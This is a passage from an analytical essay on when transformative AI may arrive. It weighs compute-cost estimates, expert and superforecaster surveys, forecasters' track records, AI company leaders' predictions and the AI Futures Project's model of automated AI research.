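The 16% probability for cost lowers the total more than any other factor. It starts from the human brain, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe performs 10^20 to 10^21 arithmetic operations a second, compared with the 10^16 or so that Cotra had used. They gave two main reasons for the higher figure. First, in one experiment it took an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single real neuron, which raises the estimate by a factor of 1,000. Second, a neuron fires about once a second but could fire a hundred times, so the computation that determines whether it fires must happen much more often than the firing itself. This raises the estimate by another factor of 100.

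An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, did about 10^15 useful operations a second and might cost $2.50 an hour to rent in bulk. At that rate, a brain's worth of computation would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, and the price had to fall by a factor of about 100,000. Sanders and Allen expected better chips to cut it by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2043. The rest of the reduction would have to come from AGI that needs a thousandth of the brain's computation or less. Because they had little idea how much computation AGI would need, they spread the probability evenly over ten bands, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain to a hundred thousand brains.

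With Cotra's estimate of the brain's computing power, the same arithmetic gives a cost of about $25 an hour on 2023 chips, so the step is already almost complete. The result therefore depends almost entirely on which estimate is the better guide to how much computing power AI needs.

The higher estimate, that a human-equivalent worker needs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, now looks unreliable. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. By that estimate, 15 million H100s could run only 15 to 150 workers. Yet Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. These agents are not yet equivalent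 to people. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of employees. But if intelligence took as much computation as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought, models that run on so little should be far worse than they are.

Prices have also fallen quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The most striking example in Roodman and Bye's summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), is a score of 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. The price of reaching that score fell from 30 cents a question, with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025, to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues,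 2025) found a somewhat slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At these rates, a fall of five powers of ten would take between four and a half and just over seven years.

The trend may not continue that far. The price of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The prices buyers pay have also fallen much more slowly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used posted prices for more than 3,000 models and found that, adjusted for quality, they only about halved each year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold fall would take almost 16 years. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more text per task, and this outweighed the lower price of text. Zhu's index is fragile, though, because leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training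 data changes the yearly rate by two thirds.

Both findings can be right. A buyer content with last year's performance can get it for far less, while one who always uses the newest reasoning model may save nothing. The $25 step concerns a fixed level of performance, so Roodman's measure fits it better, but prices for human-level work cannot start to fall until AI can do that work.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the length of task AI could complete doubled about every three months, and that this rate hardly changed when AI was limited to a small fraction of the cost of human labour. AI may have succeeded mainly on the cheaper tasks of each length, which would make the result look better than it is. Even allowing for that, 16% is too low, and an estimate between 50% and 90% is easier to defend.

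### Chips, power and robots

For the fifth step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated how much hardware AI would need to do a tenth of the world's work. Excluding training, they arrived at the equivalent of 2 billion to 200 billion H100s. The world had the equivalent of 15 million in January 2026. Growth of 33% a year would bring that to the bottom of the range by 2043, and growth of 75% a year would bring it to the top. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity has recently grown by 160% in a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped specialised AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had estimated that in early 2023 Nvidia was producing about a million older, weaker chips a year.

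Growth at this pace may not last. Li and Bye report that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors, limits how many AI chips anyone can make, and data centres take time to build. Power may also fall short. The world's AI chips drew about 10 gigawatts in January 2026, while the paper's estimate of the power needed to run AGI in 2038 ranged from 30 gigawatts, about what California generates, to 3,000, even with an assumed hundredfold gain in efficiency. The gap between 10 and 30 gigawatts is small enough that 80% seems more reasonable than 46%, unless training AGI needs far more hardware than running it.

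There is less reason to change the robot estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed $10 of the $25 an hour for the robot's body. A robot that lasts 20,000 hours could then cost $200,000, and Tesla has said that its Optimus robot might sell for as little as $20,000. Making enough robots is harder, and cheaper computation does little to speed up production. Doing the physical share of a tenth of the world's work would take about 40 million new robots a year, and Tesla took 13 years from its first car to reach a million cars a year.

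### Which factors carry the result

| Change to the published figures | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Robots unnecessary (60% becomes 100%) | 0.7% |
| Chips and power at 80% | 0.7% |
| Cost at 80% | 2% |
| Cost and learning both at 80% | 4% |
| Cost, learning, and chips and power all at 80% | 7% |
| The same, with robots unnecessary | 12% |
| All five technical steps certain | 38% |

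Changing the cost step alone multiplies the estimate by five, and it should probably raise the probability of the learning step too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave learning only 40% partly because they expected affordable hardware to arrive just before the deadline, leaving no time for a long apprenticeship. If the hardware arrives ten years earlier, much of that reason disappears, although 80% may still be too high for jobs in which AI has to practise on real people. They wrote that readers would find it difficult to get above 10%, and on their strict definition, doing so does take several large changes.

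The last five steps also depend on timing. Their combined probability of 38% assumes that success would most likely come in the final five years, when even a short delay could push it past the deadline. If the technical work were complete by 2035, a three-year delay from a war or depression would still leave time to succeed by 2043. Raising the 38% to 60% changes the 7% in the table to 11% and the 12% to 18%.

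## What surveyed researchers and forecasters expect

The forecasts by Karnofsky and by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders each depend on how one or two people weighed a long argument. Surveys combine the answers of many informed people, which evens out individual quirks but not mistakes that most respondents share. Two surveys are large and recent enough to be worth using. AI Impacts questioned AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a standing panel of experts in April and May 2026.

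### The AI Impacts survey

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run its survey of AI researchers four times. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that for the 2024 round, her team emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

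When nine in ten people don't reply to a survey, those who do may have unusual views. Grace describes the precautions against this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which mainly covers the 2023 round. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, respondents received about $50, and 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. The response rate in 2023 was 15%, compared with 4% for a similar survey by another team. Grace's team also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to take part and expected HLMI earlier, so a representative sample would probably have produced a slightly earlier date.

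The 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Including more of them would not necessarily have produced earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute has found no clear difference between the forecasts of industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists, although only about a quarter of its industry members work for the biggest AI companies.

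Some respondents see three dates and give a probability for each, while others see three probabilities and give a date for each. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement calls, as Adamczewski explains. The headline date is the median of the combined curve.

For HLMI, that year was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which were held before and after ChatGPT's release. Every round has given an earlier date than the one before, and forecasters who can predict which way they will revise next should already have done so. This is some reason to expect a date before 2042 in the next round, especially since the latest answers are now two years old.

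### Every task and every occupation

In the 2024 round, the forecast date for machines that can do every occupation was 2098, 56 years after the date for every task. The date for occupations should be no later, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the gap between the 2023 forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation" makes no sense. He thought respondents had reasoned much more clearly about tasks, and that even 2047 was on the late side. Grace's team doesn't know why the gap is so large, although the wording probably contributes. Perhaps "every task" sounds abstract, while "every occupation" makes people think of nurses and plumbers and the awkward parts of their jobs. The gap shrank from 105 years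 in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

A planner's value for p depends heavily on which question is used. Suppose again that the yearly chance is constant until the event happens, an assumption that fits the survey well. With the 2023 medians, it implies a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation of occupations by 2037, the same years that the respondents' combined answers gave. With the 2024 medians, it implies a 44% chance of HLMI between 2027 and 2041, but only a 13% chance that machines become able to do every occupation in that time.

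Reporting either 2042 or 2098 alone as the date AI researchers expect would be misleading. The HLMI figure is the better starting point for TAI, because HLMI requires at least as much of AI as PASTA does. But the occupations figure is still a sign that researchers' opinions about the distant future are not very settled. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

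The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and is due to continue until 2028. It started with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round of its survey, whereas LEAP asks the same people new questions every month. Many of these questions will have a clear answer within a few years, so the organisers can measure who has been right.

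Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth wave of LEAP, in which panelists made forecasts about AGI. AGI was defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. For the forecast, AGI counts as achieved if more than half of LEAP's panelists agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

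The median expert gave transformative AI an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it happens, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, but their median year was slightly earlier, at 2047.

The experts' dates for AGI, including the median of 2050, assume that it arrives this century. Allowing for an 80% chance that it does, the probability of AGI is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and it reaches 50% in about 2057. If the probability is spread evenly between 2039 and 2050, the chance of AGI by 2041 is 29.5% assuming it arrives before 2100, or about 24% without that assumption.

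This is only an approximation, because multiplying the medians of two sets of answers need not give the median of the products. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 10%, 50% and 29% chance of arriving by 2041. The two medians, 80% and 29%, multiply to 23%. But the panelists' overall chances for 2041 are 9.5%, 40% and 14.5%, with a median of 14.5%. Calculating the true median requires the individual answers. Without them, the figures don't justify an estimate more precise than "roughly a quarter".

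LEAP's panel forecasts AGI later than AI Impacts' respondents forecast HLMI, even though LEAP's AGI should in most respects be easier to build, because it doesn't have to do physical work or be cheaper than people. One reason may be that someone has to sell the system and a majority of the panel has to recognise it. Another may be that AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, as Mowshowitz notes. Its dates therefore leave out much of the danger from wars and depressions that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to count, and a planner who uses the 44% should reduce it somewhat to allow for that danger.

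LEAP also asks directly about AI's effect on society, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at Level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI will have reached exactly Level 8 by 2040, 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10. Adding the last two gives a 35% chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's, which is close to the definition of TAI. Superforecasters gave 31.5%.

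The panel gives a transformed society by 2040 a better chance than AGI by 2041. This is partly because the 35% is an average, which a minority of very high answers can pull up, while the AGI figure comes from medians. Some panelists may also think that AI can transform society without passing the AGI test. Level 9 may be a slightly looser standard than TAI, since the institute has also given the printing press as an example of it.

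The table applies each survey's figure to the hypothetical drug from earlier, which has a 50% chance of existing by 2041 with TAI and a 10% chance without it, before allowing for any lag.

| Survey question | Chance by the end of 2041 | Chance of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: HLMI | 44% | 28% |
| AI Impacts: every occupation | 13% | 15% |
| LEAP: AGI | 24% | 20% |
| LEAP: effect on the scale of agriculture or greater | 35% (by 2040) | 24% |

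Averages and medians also don't show how much the panelists disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's report on the first three waves, attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Recruiting more experts would not reduce either source of variation.

### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

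Experts surveyed for the same report estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose the slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", the scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The figure appeared in the report as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and attracted a lot of attention, but the experts had not given that probability.

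Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through why it matters. A forecast of other people's votes combines a belief about AI with a belief about the voters. Suppose a panelist thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and 20% would choose it anyway if it were not. If this panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the expected vote share is

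0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Conversely, if the same panelist had forecast a vote share of 23%, their implied chance of rapid progress would be only about 4%. So the published 23% is compatible with very different beliefs about AI. Nobody knows how many panelists read the question correctly, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended asking about votes, which anyone can count, because nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress". They also pointed out that the report's main findings had other support. Both points are fair, but readers would have learned more about what experts believe from a direct question. titotal suggested asking panelists for both their own probabilities and their forecasts of the vote.

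Bouchard also criticized the scenarios because even the "slow" one had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers by the end of 2030. Panelists who expected less had no slower scenario to choose, which may have led some of them to forecast faster progress than they would have if asked differently.

The AGI question from 2026 is better because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. The answers still depend on how reliable panelists think the panel is, but this matters less. In titotal's example, someone who gives an event a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 10% chance of judging wrongly whether or not it happens, should forecast a 28% chance that the panel will say it happened.

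### How accurate the forecasts have been

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that nobody has a track record at predicting AGI. But forecasters do have a record on smaller questions about AI. Respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey predicted dates for 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared those dates with events after ChatGPT's release and found that the researchers had been about right overall. The 2022 respondents did worse, because they expected several milestones to take years and language models reached them within months.

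Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts for 2025 with results on several benchmarks and judged most of the forecasts fairly good. Forecasters expected a score of 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and the best AI scored 72.6%. They were almost exactly right about a set of very hard mathematics problems. Their one big miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

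By 2026, AI was further ahead of the forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored about 18 months of predictions by LEAP's groups, company leaders and himself. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. The table shows his main results, excluding those for mathematics, where the forecasts were even further off.

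| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average forecaster) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | about 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
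| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, at a yearly rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | none yet (most forecasters) | none yet |

The forecasts of task length went out of date unusually fast. When the eighth wave of LEAP opened on 20 April 2026, METR's longest measurement at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030. If METR's figure is right, task length would have to double only about once every three years from then to meet that forecast. Todd expects about six hours by the end of 2026.

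Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts. Among people who answered the question about AI's effect on society in both 2025 and 2026, the average forecast rose by 0.39 levels for superforecasters and 0.20 for experts. Superforecasters now expect AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2028, while experts expect this in 2030.

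Todd blames his own errors partly on caution about a new trend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or fall back, so he often forecast something halfway between. This was a reasonable hedge, but progress stayed fast. Other forecasters may have done the same, in which case the misses on different benchmarks are weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of independent misses would be. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and he has some stake in the conclusion because he had argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

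The last row of the table is the most important for planners. Forecasters underestimated what AI could do and how much companies would earn from it, but were right that the economy as a whole would hardly change yet. AI's early success on benchmarks supports expecting its capabilities sooner, but there is little evidence about how long wider changes will take to follow. Moving every date in a plan earlier would therefore be a mistake.

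Suppose that the surveys are generally biased towards late dates, and that AGI and HLMI will arrive in half the time they imply. By a rough calculation, the median for HLMI would then be 2033 instead of 2042, and the chance of it between 2027 and 2041 would rise from 44% to 69%. The chance of LEAP's AGI by 2041 would rise from 24% to about 50%. Todd's scoring does not show that errors over 18 months carry over to 15-year forecasts, and one of the obstacles that forecasters have in mind may still turn out to be real. But since 2022 the forecast dates have mostly been too late, which is a reason to adjust the surveys' probabilities upwards.

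### What company leaders say

The heads of AI companies have given much earlier dates than the survey respondents. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, and suggested in August 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away.

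All four run companies that need investors, customers and skilled staff, and predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps to attract them. A leader whose prediction turns out to be wrong faces only minor consequences. But these leaders see unreleased models and know their companies' plans, which most survey respondents don't.

Their short-term predictions have more often been early than wrong altogether. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), by the anonymous tracker AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Three of those four came from company leaders: Musk's forecast for 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of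 the code added to the company's codebase, so Amodei was about a year early, at least about his own company.

Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, it will take six to eighteen. If the rule held over longer periods, Altman's four years would become four to twelve, and AGI would arrive between 2029 and 2037. That range is well inside the fifteen-year window, but applying the rule to a four-year forecast goes far beyond the evidence for it.

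Some forecasters outside the AI companies have moved closer to the company leaders' views, in response to a report that came out after both surveys. On 5 November 2026, METR published the report, by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there, judged by test scores, was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, in 2027. Cotra has said that some of the evidence, taken at face value, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. These forecasters belong to a small community and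 are reacting to the same report, so a planner shouldn't count their revisions as independent forecasts.

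## The AI Futures Project's model of when AI research is automated

Kokotajlo's early dates depend on the idea that AI will soon take over AI research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents this idea as a detailed story in which AI agents automate programming and then AI research during 2027, after which each generation of AI builds a better one. Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, has since built a model of the same process and updates it every few months. Planners can use the model to see which assumptions produce an early date and to try others.

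### From automated coding to superintelligence

The model's first major milestone is Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) comes later and is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all these tasks. TED-AI could do all the mental work that Karnofsky's PASTA requires, so the date it arrives is a better guide to the timing of TAI than the date AC arrives.

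Progress in the model depends on effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, like the quantity Cotra forecast. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, close to the rate since Cotra's 2020 report.

With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. That helps researchers find better algorithms, which increase effective compute further. After AC, the speed of this loop depends mostly on "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run. Kokotajlo expects AI's taste to improve faster than his colleague Eli Lifland does. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland explained that when he changed only this rate in Kokotajlo's version of the model to his own figure, the time from AC to superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75 years.

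The August 2026 version also accounts for the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm, which earlier versions overlooked. This correction lowers the model's probability of very fast progress after AC. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, suspects that the model omits other delays of this kind, so in a quarter of his simulations he sets a minimum of six months between AC and TED-AI.

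### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project originally forecast the arrival of AC from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the measure's appeal. Models soon reach the top score on an ordinary benchmark, but METR rates each task by how long it takes a human expert, so weak and strong models can be compared on one scale.

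Nobody knows what length of task corresponds to AC, and the project concedes that perhaps no finite length does. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required length from three years to one, at 80% success, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If task length doubles every four months, as he then estimated, that change alone brings AC about six months closer. Forecasters disagree about whether the doublings will speed up. At a steady four months per doubling, task length would grow from METR's figure of 3.1 hours in May 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours by mid-2029. Accelerating growth could bring that date much closer. The measurements have also become less reliable. METR (2026) warned that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts.

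Another method extrapolates from company revenue. The leading AI company's yearly revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points, or about a year's progress, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The project extends this trend to the revenue it guesses a company would have when it first reaches AC. That guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but if revenue grows sixfold a year, the middle of the project's range, such an error moves the date by only 15 months.

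A more serious weakness is that revenue can rise for reasons unrelated to AI's ability, such as when a company devotes more of its chips to customers. Readers of the AI Futures Project's update added that competition could hold revenue down even as AI improved, and that suppliers who finance their own customers could raise revenue without any improvement in AI.

The project's preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo gives this method about half the total weight. The uplift that corresponds to AC is easier to estimate than the corresponding task length or revenue, but today's uplift is harder to measure than today's task length or revenue.

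All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he found striking. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland saw the output of a simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. They admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

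### The simple uplift model

An uplift of 1x means that AI doesn't help at all, so the quantity to follow is uplift minus one. The simple model assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. If U is today's uplift, A is the uplift at AC and D is the doubling time, then

time until AC = D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2x for today's uplift, 20x for the uplift at AC and five months for the doubling time. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028. If AI makes programmers only 20% faster today, a fifth of the benefit Kokotajlo estimates, uplift minus one starts at 0.2 and needs 6.6 doublings, or 33 months, which delays AC by a year to May 2029.

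| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | May 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | February 2030 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | April 2030 |
| 1.2x | 10 months | 20x | February 2032 |

If uplift was 2x in August 2026, AC would arrive after the fifteen-year window only if the doubling time averaged more than about 43 months. A steady trend therefore gives AC well before 2041 even with pessimistic inputs, so anyone who doubts that AC will arrive by 2041 has to argue that the trend will break.

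Estimates of today's uplift vary widely, and Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between them. METR found between 1.04x and 1.2x in an experiment, but thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole, so his figure for coding alone would probably be somewhat higher.

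There is less evidence for the doubling time. An earlier Anthropic survey, in September 2025, found an uplift of 1.25x. Going from that to 4x in seven months means that uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of the usual trend, and then to five months out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. He accepts that employees probably exaggerate, but argues that this wouldn't create a trend unless the exaggeration was growing. That's reasonable, but the surveys used different measures. The earlier figure is the median among very heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean, which a few very high answers can pull up.

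One reader asked why a speed-up should indicate when a company could do without programmers, since multiplying human output by 20 achieves nothing if there are no humans. Part of the answer is that the definition of AC compares losing the programmers with losing the AI. A company with an uplift of 20x that lost its AI would keep one twentieth of its coding speed, so it would rather lose its programmers if AI alone could manage more than a twentieth. With an uplift of 2x, AI alone would have to manage more than half. High uplift therefore makes AC easier to reach but doesn't guarantee it, because AI alone will finish nothing if a single essential step still needs a person. The project replied that AI is already taking over more and more of the work and that it expects this to continue until no such steps remain.

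The full model also allows for growth in computing and research staff, and in it uplift minus one doubles faster as AC approaches. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the uplift method gives a median of October 2027 and an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. This median is seven months earlier than the simple calculation's, even though the full model typically puts AC at an uplift of 32x.

### The authors' own dates

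Each author adjusts the model's output. In August Kokotajlo's forecast for AC was one month earlier than the model's and slightly more confident. He thinks progress after AC will be faster than the model predicts. His median for TED-AI was November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027. By late November he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated during 2027.

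Lifland's dates are later. In April his median for AC was mid-2030, two years after Kokotajlo's, and in August the project said its forecasts had become only slightly earlier. He adds time because the model may contain mistakes nobody has noticed. An earlier version gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, but Lifland chose 2030, and he now thinks he was right to. He also adds a little time for the difficulty of finding good training data. He shortens the period after AC because AI could help design and manufacture chips, which the model doesn't include. His median for TED-AI was January 2035 at the start of 2026, and in April he moved it about a year and a half earlier.

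Lifland attributes much of his disagreement with Kokotajlo over the date of AC to intuition. When Kokotajlo extrapolates the progress of coding agents, 2027 or 2028 feels right to him, but Lifland feels it will take longer. A reader of the AI Futures Project's update on LessWrong commented that their forecasts hadn't moved closer together as Kokotajlo's date approached, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

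Halstead's inputs gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this overconfident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. If the yearly chance implied by the reduced figures continued after 2035, the chance of AC by the end of 2041 would be 92%.

All these forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. The project settled on this condition only in August. Its earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, although some authors had assumed there would be none.

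A planner therefore has to account for the chance of a slowdown. As an invented example, suppose there is a one in three chance that governments impose strict limits, which would cut Halstead's 60% for January 2030 to 15%. His overall forecast would then be 45%. Some limits are plausible, since ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that even the head of Anthropic called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its work. A delay of a few years would lower the chance of AC by 2041 less than the chance by 2030, but it would leave less time to develop a drug or build a factory.

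### Later, then earlier

Many readers took *AI 2027* as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story roughly followed the median Kokotajlo held when they began writing.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, according to a recording of the project's announcement. Newspapers treated this as a retreat. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, following The Guardian, reported that the team now expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive around 2034.

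The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that within three months Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The length of tasks that new models could complete had kept growing quickly, so both forecasters shortened their estimates of its doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Coding agents had also become much more popular, and Anthropic's had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Medians that move by well over a year on three months of evidence are not a firm basis for planning, though all these dates fall before 2033.

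The project also compares events with the scenario in *AI 2027*. By August it judged that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario begins in April 2025 and reaches AC about 21 months later. At 75% of that pace, AC would take about 28 months and arrive in mid-2027. The range of 70% to 90% puts AC between March and October 2027, and a pace of 60% would put it in early 2028.

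These dates assume that events keep falling behind the story at the same rate, and the estimated pace depends on what the project counts. In April it put the pace at about 65%, and it has since dropped some old predictions from the comparison. Its worst numerical miss was on public attention to AI, which, as one reader pointed out, doesn't make AI advance any faster. Leaving that measure out would raise the estimated pace. The story's political predictions have been less accurate, because China has not merged its AI projects into a single national effort as it does in the mid-2026 chapter.

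### How much AI research AI already does

The model's feedback loop requires AI to speed up AI research, and the leading companies now publish figures on this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes several measures, the best known of which is an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that to "lead" is to complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, AI either did large portions under close human direction or worked more independently. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area.

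The estimate comes from internal records such as Slack messages and relies on AI to assess work that AI has done, a risk Anthropic acknowledges, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The figure is also a poor measure of how much Claude speeds up research. Even if it were a share of people's working time, and Claude's part took no time, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from work that people and AI share. The share of code that AI writes is even harder to interpret. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that AI could write 90% of a company's code and still make its engineers less than twice as fast, because AI makes it so easy to produce code of little value.

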